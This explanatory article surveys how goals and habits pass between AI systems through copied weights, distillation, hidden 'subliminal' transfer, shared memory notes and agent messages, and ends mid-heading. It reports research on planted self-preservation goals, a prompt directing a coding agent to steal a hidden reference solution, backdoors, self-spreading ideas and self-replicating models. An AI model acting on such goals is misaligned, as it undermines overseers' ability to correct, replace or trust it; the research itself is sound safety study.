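# How goals and dispositions pass from one AI system to another

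## What can pass between AI systems, and what vertical and horizontal mean

An AI system can acquire a goal or a habit from another AI system. The developer of a new model may start from a copy of an old one, or train the new one on text that the old one wrote. An assistant may also read notes that a different assistant wrote. Any of these routes may pass on a *disposition*, which is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as a preference, a habit of refusing, or a goal the system pursues. Biologists who study infection, and later scholars of human culture, called transmission from parent to offspring vertical and transmission between contemporaries horizontal. The distinction matters for AI systems because a trait that passes only from a model to its descendants calls for different checks from one that can spread between unrelated systems while they are in use.

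### Weights, context and stored notes

Suppose an assistant has come to value its own continued operation, in the sense that it finds reasons to delay when a user asks for help planning its replacement, and recommends whichever of two equally good plans keeps it running. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied assistants roughly like this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. In one set-up, a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's request) described only what the assistant cared about, for instance that its continued operation was essential to its users. The researchers had to plant the trait because current models with safety training do not generally pursue such goals. Much of the other evidence on how dispositions pass between AI systems also comes from planted traits.

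The tendency could be stored in the model's *weights*. Modern AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, training algorithms adjust these strengths when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. The weights stop changing when training ends, and from then on they determine how the model responds to any input. An assistant with self-preservation in its weights would have that tendency in every conversation, whoever the user was.

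Developers set a model's weights in stages. They first pre-train it on an enormous and varied body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a *base model*, which has broad knowledge but no particular task. They then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples or by rewarding the outputs they want. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's base model into a customer-service assistant therefore starts with whatever tendencies that model already had, including unwanted ones.

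The tendency could instead come from the *context*, the text a model has before it as it works: the system prompt, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents it has opened. Context affects behaviour without changing the model's weights. The planted prompts of Das and colleagues worked this way, so an operator who deleted one would restore the model's ordinary behaviour.

Most of the systems that matter here are *agents*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can, with little to no human oversight, make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. In practice an agent is a model plus the software around it, and that software often includes a memory. In the systems Das and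 colleagues describe, the memory is a store of notes that the agent can add to and that the software loads into the context at the start of every session.

Stored notes are thus a third place where a tendency can be kept. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026), a paper on communication with advanced AI, usefully distinguishes retrievable memory from both knowledge in the weights and the current context window. A note has an effect only when something loads it into the context, but it can outlast the session that produced it by months. If the assistant writes on Monday that its users depend on its staying online, and the note is loaded on Tuesday, the new session starts with that sentence in its context without any retraining.

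### Dispositions, facts and instructions

Much of what passes between AI systems is information or one-off instructions rather than dispositions. One agent may inform another that the operator will shut down a server on Friday. This changes what the second agent can take into account, but an agent with no concern for its own survival will note the date and continue working. The first agent may also ask the second to copy the log files before Friday. That instruction directs a single act and no longer applies once that act is done. A disposition affects behavior repeatedly, including in situations that nobody listed beforehand. For example, the assistant in the running example would also behave differently when asked to review a budget that cut its own hosting.

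Das and colleagues wrote pairs of system prompts that illustrate the difference between an instruction and a disposition. In one scenario, a coding agent faces an impossible task. The explicit version of the prompt directs the agent to exploit a weakness in the machine's package cache, fetch the hidden reference solution, submit it, and record the trick for future sessions. The other version only describes a character who is slow to accept that anything is impossible, distrusts what a service claims about itself, and habitually keeps notes on what an environment permits. The first prompt is an instruction and the second is much closer to a disposition, but both are only text in the context. Dispositions therefore shouldn't be equated with weights, or instructions with context.

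The distinction is even less clear when a stored note has the form "always do X". Suppose the assistant leaves the note "Always start a backup copy of this assistant before any maintenance." The note is grammatically an instruction, but the software loads it into every session, so the agent starts a backup copy before every maintenance job. An observer who saw only the behaviour could reasonably call it a stable tendency.

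One way to settle such a case is to ask which thing has the tendency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates an AI *model*, such as GPT-5, from an AI *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface, filters, web access and other parts. The agent with the note is a system, and it has a disposition to make backup copies, but the model inside it does not. Deleting the note would test this. If the behaviour stops, the note was producing it; if it continues, the weights or some other text must be producing it. How broad the behaviour is gives weaker evidence. A note about backups applies only to backups, while a concern for survival in the weights would probably affect other behaviour too. But a note can also be broad ("this assistant's continued operation matters to its users"), and then breadth does little to show whether the note or the weights are responsible.

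### Six routes

A *route* is a physical way in which a disposition gets from one system to another. Six of them cover the known cases.

| Route | What happens | What it changes in the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Someone duplicates a model's weights and runs the copy elsewhere | Weights: the copy has the same ones from the start |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Someone trains a copy of a model further, or merges the weights of related models into one | Weights |
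| Distillation | A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher | Weights |
| Training on other models' text | A model's training data include text that other models wrote; in hidden transfer, the text has nothing to do with the trait that passes | Weights |
| Shared memory | A later session, or another agent, reads stored notes or files | Context only |
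| Messages | One running agent sends text to another | Context only |

Fine-tuning and distillation are easy to confuse because distillation often involves fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers, but they pass different things to the new model. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as preserving the base model's internal representations and distillation as transferring the mapping from inputs to outputs, so a distilled student may produce the same answers by different internal means. A fine-tuned descendant of the assistant that values its continued operation would start with the weights that produce this tendency. A distilled student would see only the teacher's answers, and one might expect it to pick up the tendency only if those answers showed it. The exception is hidden transfer, also called *subliminal learning*, in which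 a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait.

The last column of the table helps show how long an acquired disposition lasts. A change of weights lasts until somebody trains the model again or withdraws it, while a change of context ends with the session unless a note or a file brings the same text back. A tendency that began as a line of text in a note may also end up in the weights if a developer trains the next model on transcripts of agents that were acting on that note.

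### Vertical, oblique and horizontal

The words vertical and horizontal come from the study of disease. García-Ordóñez and Pagán (2024), in *Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses*, credit the grouping to the cancer researcher Ludwik Gross and others in the 1940s. Gross (1951), in *Pathogenic Properties, and “Vertical” Transmission of the Mouse Leukemia Agent*, defined vertical transmission as the passage of a parasitic agent from one generation to another. His examples were microbes that pass through the eggs of ticks and a tumour virus that passes through the milk of mice. Horizontal transmission occurs between individuals of the same generation, as with smallpox or malaria. Young mice drink the milk after they are born, so "vertical" describes the relation between giver and receiver, not when or how the agent passes between them.

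Gross used the term when studying why leukaemia seemed to run in families. He took newborn or very young mice from lines in which the disease was almost unknown (under 0.07 per cent of animals), injected them with material from a leukaemic strain, and let them grow up and breed. He did not inject their 27 offspring, but 13 of them developed leukaemia. In one of the five families, both parents died without any sign of the disease, yet one of their three offspring developed it. A parent could therefore carry the agent and pass it on without showing the trait. Studies of AI dispositions often use the same design, in which researchers plant a trait in one system and then look for it in systems they did not alter directly.

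The geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman, at Stanford, brought the terms from the study of disease to the study of culture. Shen and Feldman (2021), in *Cultural versus biological inheritance*, recall that the work began in 1972 as a response to public claims, based on the resemblance between relatives, that intelligence was mainly genetic. In a 1973 paper, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman showed mathematically that when parents pass a trait directly to their children through upbringing, the trait can look highly heritable without any genetic transmission. Similarly, two related AI models may behave alike because of their common weights or because of shared training data, and the resemblance alone doesn't show which.

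In their 1981 book Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman built a mathematical theory of parent–child, teacher–student and peer–peer transmission. The three-part scheme became standard, and Acerbi and Parisi (2006), in *Cultural Transmission Between and Within Generations*, cite it from that book and from the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985), in these terms:

- *Vertical* transmission goes from parents to their offspring.
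- *Oblique* transmission goes from individuals of one generation to unrelated individuals of the next.
- *Horizontal* transmission goes between individuals of the same generation.

Human genes are the clearest example of vertical transmission, since a child gets them only from its two biological parents. Smallpox spreads horizontally, by contact. Human culture passes in all three ways. In Stanford News Service's *Q&A with Stanford’s Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*, Feldman says people learn religious attitudes and political preferences from their parents, and tastes in food, clothing and entertainment from their peers. He names teachers as the typical oblique source.

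Speed is one reason to keep the modes apart, and a textbook chapter on models of cultural evolution, *Vertical and horizontal transmission*, shows where the difference comes from. Let $p$ be the share of a population that has some trait. In the vertical model a child of two parents with the trait always gets it, and a child of one parent with it and one without gets it with probability $b$. The share in the next generation is then

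$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)b = p + (2b-1)\,p(1-p).$$

With $b = 0.6$, a rare trait grows by about 20 per cent a generation. In the horizontal model, each individual without the trait meets $n$ others of its own generation, and each of those who has the trait converts it with probability $g$. The chance of conversion is $1-(1-gp)^n$, or roughly $ngp$ while the trait is rare. With $g = 0.1$ and $n = 2$, growth is again about 20 per cent, and the two curves look alike in the chapter's simulations. With $n = 5$, growth is nearer 50 per cent. Horizontal transmission is therefore faster when each learner can copy more individuals, and an agent that reads a message board with hundreds of contributors can copy many.

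Vertical and horizontal transmission can both occur in one population. Bacteria inherit genes from the cell that divided to produce them, and they also commonly acquire genes from other bacteria by horizontal gene transfer. A single infectious agent can also spread both ways. García-Ordóñez and Pagán describe cucumber mosaic virus, which passes from a plant to its seedlings through the seed and from plant to plant on aphids. Finding that a model inherited a disposition from its base model would therefore not rule out other ways the disposition can spread.

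### Where the analogy strains

The natural way to apply the biological terms to AI systems is to call transmission vertical when the receiver was made from the giver, oblique when it goes from an older generation to a younger system that was not made from the giver, and horizontal when both systems already exist and neither was made from the other. However, each definition relies on a feature of biology that AI development lacks.

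The first difficulty in applying these terms is deciding which system is the parent. A merged model has two or more parents. A distilled student often gets its starting weights from a base model and is then trained on a teacher's outputs, so either could count as its parent. Acerbi and Parisi studied a simpler version of this case. They simulated generations of 100 small neural networks, started each network with random weights, and adjusted those weights until its outputs resembled those of a successful network from the previous generation, a small-scale form of distillation. They called this oblique transmission. That term was reasonable for networks that inherited no weights, but it is less obviously right for a student that a developer builds solely to reproduce one teacher.

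Generations are not clearly separated either. They overlap even among people, and *Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission*, a tutorial on simulating culture, acknowledges that this blurs the line between oblique and horizontal transmission. Developers keep old models in service beside new ones, so a note from last year's model may reach this year's while both are running, and that transfer could be called vertical or horizontal. Das and colleagues found that weaker models could pass goals to more capable ones through such notes.

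It is also unclear what counts as one individual, because the same weights can run in thousands of sessions at once, each with its own context. A note written in Monday's session and read in Tuesday's is transmission between two systems if each session is an individual, but it is one system's memory if the individual is the model together with its memory.

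## The questions to ask of each route

The biological terms fit AI systems only loosely, so it helps to ask narrower questions that can be answered with an experiment or a developer's records. In the table, the *source* is the system that had the disposition first, the *receiver* is the system that may have acquired it, and a *carrier* is any system that has it.

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
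| Did a developer make the receiver from the source? | Whose weights the receiver started with, and which system wrote its training data |
| Must the two share ancestry for the transfer to work? | The effect of the same material on related and unrelated receivers |
| Does the disposition end up in weights or in context? | The behaviour with and without the prompts, notes and messages the receiver had read |
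| How faithful is the copy? | Source and receiver on the same tests, including tests of other behaviour |
| Can the receiver reject it? | Refusals as a share of the receivers that actually met the material |
| Can the receiver pass it on? | The behaviour of a third system that met only the receiver |
| Does the spread depend on copying carriers, or on contact? | New carriers of each kind over a fixed period |

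### The transfer effect

A receiver might have shown the behaviour without ever meeting the source. Experimenters therefore need a second group of receivers that go through the same steps with a neutral source, one that lacks the disposition. The *transfer effect* is the difference between the two rates:

$$T = r_{\text{exposed}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used this design to study hidden transfer. A system prompt told each teacher to love a particular animal, actor or politician. The teacher then continued number sequences or chess openings, and the researchers trained an exposed student on 10,000 of the results. They trained a neutral student in the same way on output from the same model without the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model and Donald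 Trump as the politician, the exposed student mentioned Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the neutral student.

They report this result as a ratio of odds, which runs into the thousands. Ratios can make changes in rare behaviour look large. A rise from 0.06 to 0.6 per cent would multiply the odds by ten, but the transfer effect would be only about half a percentage point, so it is safest to publish both rates. The effect can also be negative. Qwen students named elephants less often after training on an elephant-loving teacher's output than after training on neutral output.

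The neutral source should match the real one in everything except the disposition, which is hard to achieve. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) compares a biased teacher with control teachers on identical prompts and applies the same filter to all their output to remove revealing material. The filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's output, but at most 3 of 400 items from a control. In the worst case, only 22 of the 60 prompts survived for the biased teacher, while all 60 survived for the controls. The exposed and neutral students were therefore trained on different tasks, and the selection of tasks may itself have transmitted the trait. A stricter control would train the neutral student only on the prompts that survived for the exposed one.

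The neutral source is easier to build for notes and messages. Das and colleagues reran their experiments with the first agent's ordinary system prompt in place of the planted one, and no later agent pursued the goal. When the planted prompt stated the goal explicitly, later agents acted on it in 58 per cent of runs. All of that counts as transfer effect, because the rate with the ordinary prompt was zero.

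### Ancestry, weights and context

A model can get its weights from one model and its training data from another. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls and had it continue number sequences. They kept only the completions made of digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process for ten generations. Each generation learned from its predecessor's output but started with the original model's weights, so the third and fourth generations are siblings by weights but parent and child by training data.

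To test whether a transfer needs common ancestry, an experimenter can give the same material to an unrelated receiver. If nothing happens, the reason may be the missing ancestry, or the receiver may not respond to this kind of material from any source. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B even when the teacher was another copy of Ministral. The experimenter should therefore also give the receiver material from a teacher in its own family. If it responds to that teacher but not to the unrelated one, ancestry probably matters.

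Deleting a text to see whether a behaviour stops can give a misleading answer about whether the behaviour comes from the weights or the context. Vo and colleagues trained and tested their students with Qwen's default system prompt in place, and the tenth generation still named owls in 21.1 per cent of answers. When they removed that prompt, the same students stopped naming owls. The students' weights had still changed, and the prompt only brought the preference out, since the original model never named an owl in 300 answers. The researchers also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted from the original model's in the same direction as that of owl-loving teachers. This measure stayed positive on every question after they removed the prompt.

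As well as running the deletion test, the experimenter should therefore give the suspected text to a model that never had the suspect training. If that model also shows the behaviour, the text is enough to produce it. If it doesn't, but deleting the text removes the behaviour from the original model, the behaviour probably depends on both the weights and the text.

### Fidelity, rejection and onward transmission

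One score is rarely enough to describe how faithful a copy is. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examines teachers with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, although behaviour associated with a benchmark did pass, even through number sequences. Students trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word inherited substantially more of the backdoor. A test without the trigger would have missed the backdoor in all of these models.

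A receiver can also change in ways the experimenter was not looking for. In the animal experiments of van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen students gave a valid one-animal answer about 99 per cent of the time after neutral training, but only about half the time after training on an animal-loving teacher's output. In the politician experiments, the exposed students became less likely to refuse to name a politician. Counting only which animals and politicians the students favoured would have missed both changes.

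Rejection is easiest to study when a running agent receives a message, because the agent can answer it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on once it has adopted them. In one set-up, an agent carrying such an idea exchanged messages with a fresh agent, and the software then wiped both contexts, so that only their files remained. Some carriers kept the idea in a file that the software loaded into their system prompt, and others kept it in an ordinary file. Carriers that used an ordinary file passed the idea on in only 17 per cent of meetings. This low rate does not show strong resistance, because the carrier was responsible for the failure in 68 per cent of meetings, for example by never raising the subject, and the fresh agent in only 14 per cent. Among fresh agents that had a real chance to adopt the idea, about 45 per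 cent failed to do so, compared with about 29 per cent when the carrier had the idea in its system prompt.

Das and colleagues separated the two steps more directly by writing a harmful note into the memory themselves and recording only whether the next agent acted on it. They also showed why testing one session may be too few. In one scenario the note stayed in memory through ten unrelated sessions, but in the eleventh the agent added a warning that the standing instruction was malicious, and later sessions no longer carried out the goal. A student model has no comparable chance to object to an example during training. The nearest equivalent to rejection is training that fails to produce the trait, as happened with Ministral.

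Onward transmission needs at least a second hop, in which the receiver has contact with a third system that has had none with the original source. The first hop is a poor guide to later ones. In the owl experiment, the share of answers naming owls fell from 100 per cent in the teachers to 55.6 per cent after one step. If every later step had lost the same proportion, about 0.3 per cent would have remained after ten steps, far below the 21.1 per cent that Vo and colleagues found. Their three chains are not a random sample, because they chose two of the starting teachers for the unusually large share of their output that passed the filter.

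The error can also go the other way. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed ideas that spread well in a group of coding agents where the first carrier could message everyone. When that carrier could reach only one agent, which then had to persuade the rest, the ideas often failed at the second hop. In the experiments with paired agents, the researchers followed the chain for up to ten hops. They divided a fixed number of meetings per hop among the newest carriers, so the number of conversations did not grow exponentially.

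### Counting carriers

A simple count brings these measurements together. Let $n$ be the number of carriers at the start of some period, such as a month, and $n'$ the number at the end. Then

$$n' = n(s + bv + ch)$$

- $s$ is the share of carriers that keep the disposition. A carrier drops out if its operator retires it, retrains the disposition away, or deletes the note that produced it.
- $b$ is the number of descendants that developers make per carrier, and $v$ is the share of them that inherit the disposition.
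- $c$ is the number of contacts each carrier has with non-carriers, and $h$ is the chance that a contact passes the disposition on.

The number of carriers grows when the bracket is greater than 1. The *vertical share* is the proportion of new carriers that come from copying or descent rather than contact:

$$\frac{bv}{bv + ch}$$

It is 1 when the disposition spreads only through descendants and 0 when it spreads only by contact. Both $v$ and $h$ should be transfer effects rather than raw rates, because raw rates include systems that would have shown the behaviour anyway.

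Papadopoulos and colleagues expect an idea to spread exponentially when each carrier meets more than $1/p$ others, where $p$ is the probability that a meeting passes the idea on. This is a special case of the count in which carriers make no descendants and drop out after one period ($b = s = 0$), so $ch$ alone must exceed 1. Carriers that keep the disposition for longer need fewer contacts per period.

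The count simplifies models of parasites that spread both ways, in particular one that Lipsitch, Nowak, Ebert and May analysed in 1995. Woodruff and Best (2026), in *The effects of spatial structure on a host-parasite model*, restate that model. With the birth terms gathered into $B$, the number of infected hosts $I$ changes as follows:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = B\rho I + \beta S I - (d + \alpha + \gamma) I$$

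Here $B$ is the birth rate per infected host, $\rho$ the chance that its offspring are born infected, $S$ the number of uninfected hosts, and $\beta$ the rate at which contact infects them. The last bracket adds the rates of natural death, death from the disease and recovery. Over a short period, $B\rho$ corresponds to $bv$, $\beta S$ to $ch$, and the last bracket to the share of carriers lost, $1 - s$. We simplify by treating $B$ and $S$ as fixed, although $B$ falls as the population fills its habitat and $S$ falls as the infection spreads.

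For this reason the count fails when contacts with non-carriers run out. *Fitness effects of plasmids shape the structure of bacteria–plasmid interaction networks* has a horizontal term of $\beta p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the infected share of the population, so growth by contact slows as $p$ approaches 1. The count also fails when carriers contact the same agents. If five carriers message one agent, the formula counts five chances to gain a new carrier, but only one agent can be converted. This overlap can start early when contacts are local. Woodruff and Best placed hosts on a grid and found that a pathogen needed a higher rate of infection by contact to invade when more of its spread was between neighbours.

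The vertical share of a disposition can also change over time. In Woodruff and Best's model, most new infections came from contact early in an outbreak and from inheritance once infection was common. Raising $\beta$ even raised the vertical share in the long run, because it left fewer uninfected hosts to infect by contact. Anyone estimating the vertical share should therefore report the date and the number of carriers at the time. According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, almost all parasites that pass from parent to offspring can also spread horizontally. If dispositions in AI systems resemble parasites in this way, vertical shares between 0 and 1 should be common.

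### Three common errors

The first error is to mistake a shared cause for transmission. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that the prompts that spread best in their experiments often mentioned consciousness, resonance and networks of "nodes". Since a language model had written and revised all of these prompts, the researchers asked it for new ones that had never gone through selection. Resonance language appeared in 29 per cent of the new prompts and 22 per cent of the selected ones. Consciousness or persistence came up in 96 per cent of the new prompts and 99 per cent of the selected ones. Most of the resemblance therefore came from how one model writes, although removing the themes made some prompts spread less well. To detect this error, a neutral comparison group must share the suspected cause, as the new prompts did here.

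Repeating a goal's words is also easy to mistake for adopting the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a self-spreading instruction in its own files, described the instruction to the other agent in detail and warned against it. A search for key phrases would have counted both agents as exposed and perhaps as converted. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead asked the agents practical questions. For instance, they told agents that might have adopted an ideology of AI welfare that a user was about to shut down some outdated agents and wanted advice. Over several hops between agents, some ideas kept spreading at the same rate while the agents' answers showed less and less of the original ideology. One message about dependence on American technology became one about dependence on Linux. Word searches can be adequate for simple preferences, but someone has to check them. Vo and colleagues had a human rater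 judge 340 answers without seeing the word-search results, and the rater's judgments matched those results every time.

The third error is to treat a trait planted by a prompt as one that arose by itself. How often AI systems spread a goal in ordinary use depends on how often the goal arises and how often it then passes to another system. Das and colleagues measured only how often it passes, after an automated search for prompts that would produce the behaviour, and they claim only that the effect exists. They also did not test whether a goal acquired in training would pass in the same way. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined real activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful.

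## Copying and forking weights

The simplest way to make one AI system from another is to copy its weight file exactly. The file is a long list of numbers, and nothing in it marks which numbers produce which disposition, so whoever copies it copies every disposition in the weights, including any that nobody has noticed. If an assistant's weights made it value its own continued operation, every copy would have that tendency too, and so would every copy of a copy. A backdoor that no test has triggered would also be copied.

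Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested how closely a model's behaviour repeats when its weights stay the same. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software running it usually draws one at random. Kaya set the software to always take the most probable word and ran two small chat models twice on the same 100 requests. Both models gave the same replies, word for word, in the second run as in the first.

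### What the file leaves behind

A weight file does not include the system prompt, stored notes, tools or current context, all of which can make a large difference to how a system behaves. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty agents messaged one another freely. All ran on the same model, but each had its own persona prompt and wrote its own memory. In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, and its scores on a battery of personality tests fell far outside the range of the others. Copying that agent's weights would not have reproduced the difference, because the other agents already had the same weights.

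The researchers then gave the authoritarian agent's memory to other agents that kept their own personas, and separately gave its persona to agents that kept their own memories. Across twenty pairs, either change moved an agent's scores about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian agent's, and memory had a slightly larger effect. When they restarted a run with two agents' memories and conversations swapped, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn on. The 60 per cent figure comes from one planted persona and one model, so it may be quite different for others.

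Exact copies also come to behave differently without anyone editing their prompts. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on populations of small language models, attributes this to random sampling, different contexts, and the different memories each copy builds up as it works. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 started from the same simulated island and the same files. Every hour the software restarted the session and reset the island but kept each agent's notes and programs. After thirty hours, the agents had taken up a diverse set of activities.

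Copies of the same weights behave as a single system if the software removes randomness and gives them identical inputs. *Cognitive Cells* points out that even with randomness, averaging over many copies removes only the noise and leaves any bias that the weights produce. An auditor who questions a hundred copies has therefore tested only one set of weights.

### When a fork becomes a separate line

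A *fork* happens when someone copies a system and the two copies then run separately. Suppose a company runs one copy of its assistant in sales and another in support. After six months the copies have different notes and handle the same request differently, but their weights are still identical, and the company could undo the difference by swapping the notes.

A fork becomes a separate line when one copy acquires a difference that its own copies inherit. The difference can be a change to the weights, usually from further training, or it can be in the notes a copy keeps, if those are copied too. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model for support and another for sales, with identical weights but separate notes. If it sets up a third assistant from the support copy's weight file alone, the new assistant is no closer to support than to sales. If it also copies the support assistant's notes,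 the third assistant descends from the support assistant, even though all three run the same model.

### Copies with fewer bits

Many copies in use are not exact. To run a model on a phone or a laptop, people often *quantize* it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly test models at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the weights in each small group share only sixteen possible values, so almost every weight changes slightly.

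In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) tested how this affects a planted preference for pandas in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained some student models on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred pandas (hidden training) and others on text that openly mentioned pandas (open training). They stopped the open training when the preference was about as strong as it was after hidden training. They then asked the students for their favourite animal and recorded the probability of the answer "panda".

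| Copy | Hidden training | Open training | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 53–56% | 51% | 17% |
| 8 bits | 57% | 52% | 17% |
| 4 bits, HQQ rounding | 61–67% | 50–52% | 17% |
| 4 bits, NF4 rounding | 28–30% | 51–53% | 18% |

HQQ and NF4, two standard rounding methods, produced errors here that were the same size to within 4 per cent, but one method strengthened the hidden preference and the other removed most of it. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among neighbouring weights, keeping every error the same size, the transfer effect ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its 16-bit value. The position of the errors evidently mattered more than their size. The openly trained preference barely changed between rounding methods, but those students had trained for only 9 steps, against 342 for the others, and their weights had changed by a different amount. The experiment therefore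 can't show that hidden training itself makes a preference fragile.

Kaya found similar unpredictability in refusals, which developers train into chat models on purpose. Rounding Llama-3.2-3B's weights to 4 bits reduced its compliance with a set of jailbreak prompts from 45.0 to 34.8 per cent. The model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. The share of its continuations that an automated judge found harmful rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent. A third model showed no significant change. Random errors of the same size had an average effect near zero, and reversing the real rounding errors appeared to reverse each shift.

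Rougher compression does more damage. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), models compressed to 3 bits gave biased answers to between 6 and 21 per cent of the test items they had previously answered without bias. Compression can also bring back information that developers had tried to remove. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an earlier finding that quantized models recovered up to 83 per cent of the information they had unlearned. Two systems with identical weights can also behave differently if one operator compresses the model's working cache, where it keeps intermediate results. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that cache compression caused safety behaviour to break down at anywhere from 6 bits to 2, depending on the model.

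Quantizing weights to 8 bits looks fairly safe on this evidence, since neither Masud and Shefa nor Kaya found a clear shift in behaviour at that precision. A 4-bit copy needs its own tests, and any copy made from it will have the same rounding errors and whatever change in behaviour they caused.

### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Copying a file is only one way a language model could produce another. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares five ways and asks which would allow Darwinian evolution.

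| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Replicates, but on Hintze's argument cannot evolve |
| Retraining from an emitted program | The program's text | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model | Replicates and improves under selection |
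| Weights that mutate themselves | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Breaks down, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
| Teaching a child | The program and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Days of computing | Copies the program well and the knowledge poorly |
| Copying, then fine-tuning | The weights and a training text | Changes to the training text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

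Other researchers have published tests in which AI systems copied their own weights, so Hintze concentrated on the next three.

**Retraining from an emitted program.** The parent model writes out a program when prompted. Software that Hintze calls "the box" runs the program, which builds a new model with random weights and trains it on the program's own text. The box then prompts the new model, which writes out the same program. The offspring inherits the program's text but not the parent's weights. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, wrote the first program, which was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model with about 1.2 million weights. The model could only repeat the program.

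Hintze followed one line for three generations and sampled 20 offspring programs from each model. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14, whereas copying the weight file would have given 20 each time. All the other offspring contained errors that stopped them from working. One saved the trained model under a misspelt name, so the box never found it. To see whether a harmless error could be inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one offspring the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.". All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

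He then made 100 deliberately poor copiers, each with about 27,000 weights, compete for a fixed amount of computing. The share of offspring that were exact copies rose from about 5.5 per cent at the start to 92 per cent after 16 generations, mainly because of two mutations that changed the training settings. In another lineage, the program carried 100 facts that had no effect on reproduction, and after 300 steps 26 of the lines stating them had changed. A disposition with no effect on reproduction would presumably decay in the same way here, whereas file copying would preserve it indefinitely.

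A parent model can emit a program that copies the parent's weights and randomly alters a few of them. Hintze tested this with models of 10,761 weights each, whose programs also contained a controller for a simple game of catching and avoiding blocks. The experiment ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The controllers handled half of the trials correctly at first and reached only 57 to 60 per cent on average. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them.

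Another 12 populations at that rate stopped changing. In each, the models had begun adding two characters that turned the mutation instruction into a comment, so every child was an exact copy. These models took over because none of their children had a fatal mutation. Hintze ran 80 further populations in which exact copies had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

For a more realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pre-trained model with 0.6 billion weights, as the parent. It was too small to write a working program for training a child model, so he first fine-tuned it to output one. The program sampled text from the parent and trained a child, starting from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next word. The child also trained on the program itself at regular intervals.

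With 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the parent's text, the child had learned the program well. Of 16 programs drawn from the child, 13 worked and 11 were exact. It acquired much less of the parent's knowledge. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, while the parent answered 79, and on seven standard benchmarks it recovered about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. It did worst on text unlike what the parent wrote unprompted, which fits the known tendency of models trained on model output to lose what is rare in that output. Hintze measured knowledge and skills rather than dispositions, but a disposition that seldom shows in the parent's ordinary writing would probably be at similar risk of being lost.

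This child took about two days to train on a rented H200 data-centre chip and cost $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days. At that rate, a single consumer card would need about four and a half years to produce 100 children. A program from one of the less-trained children produced a grandchild, but it was trained on only 100 million tokens, and none of its own programs worked.

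### Whether exact copies can evolve

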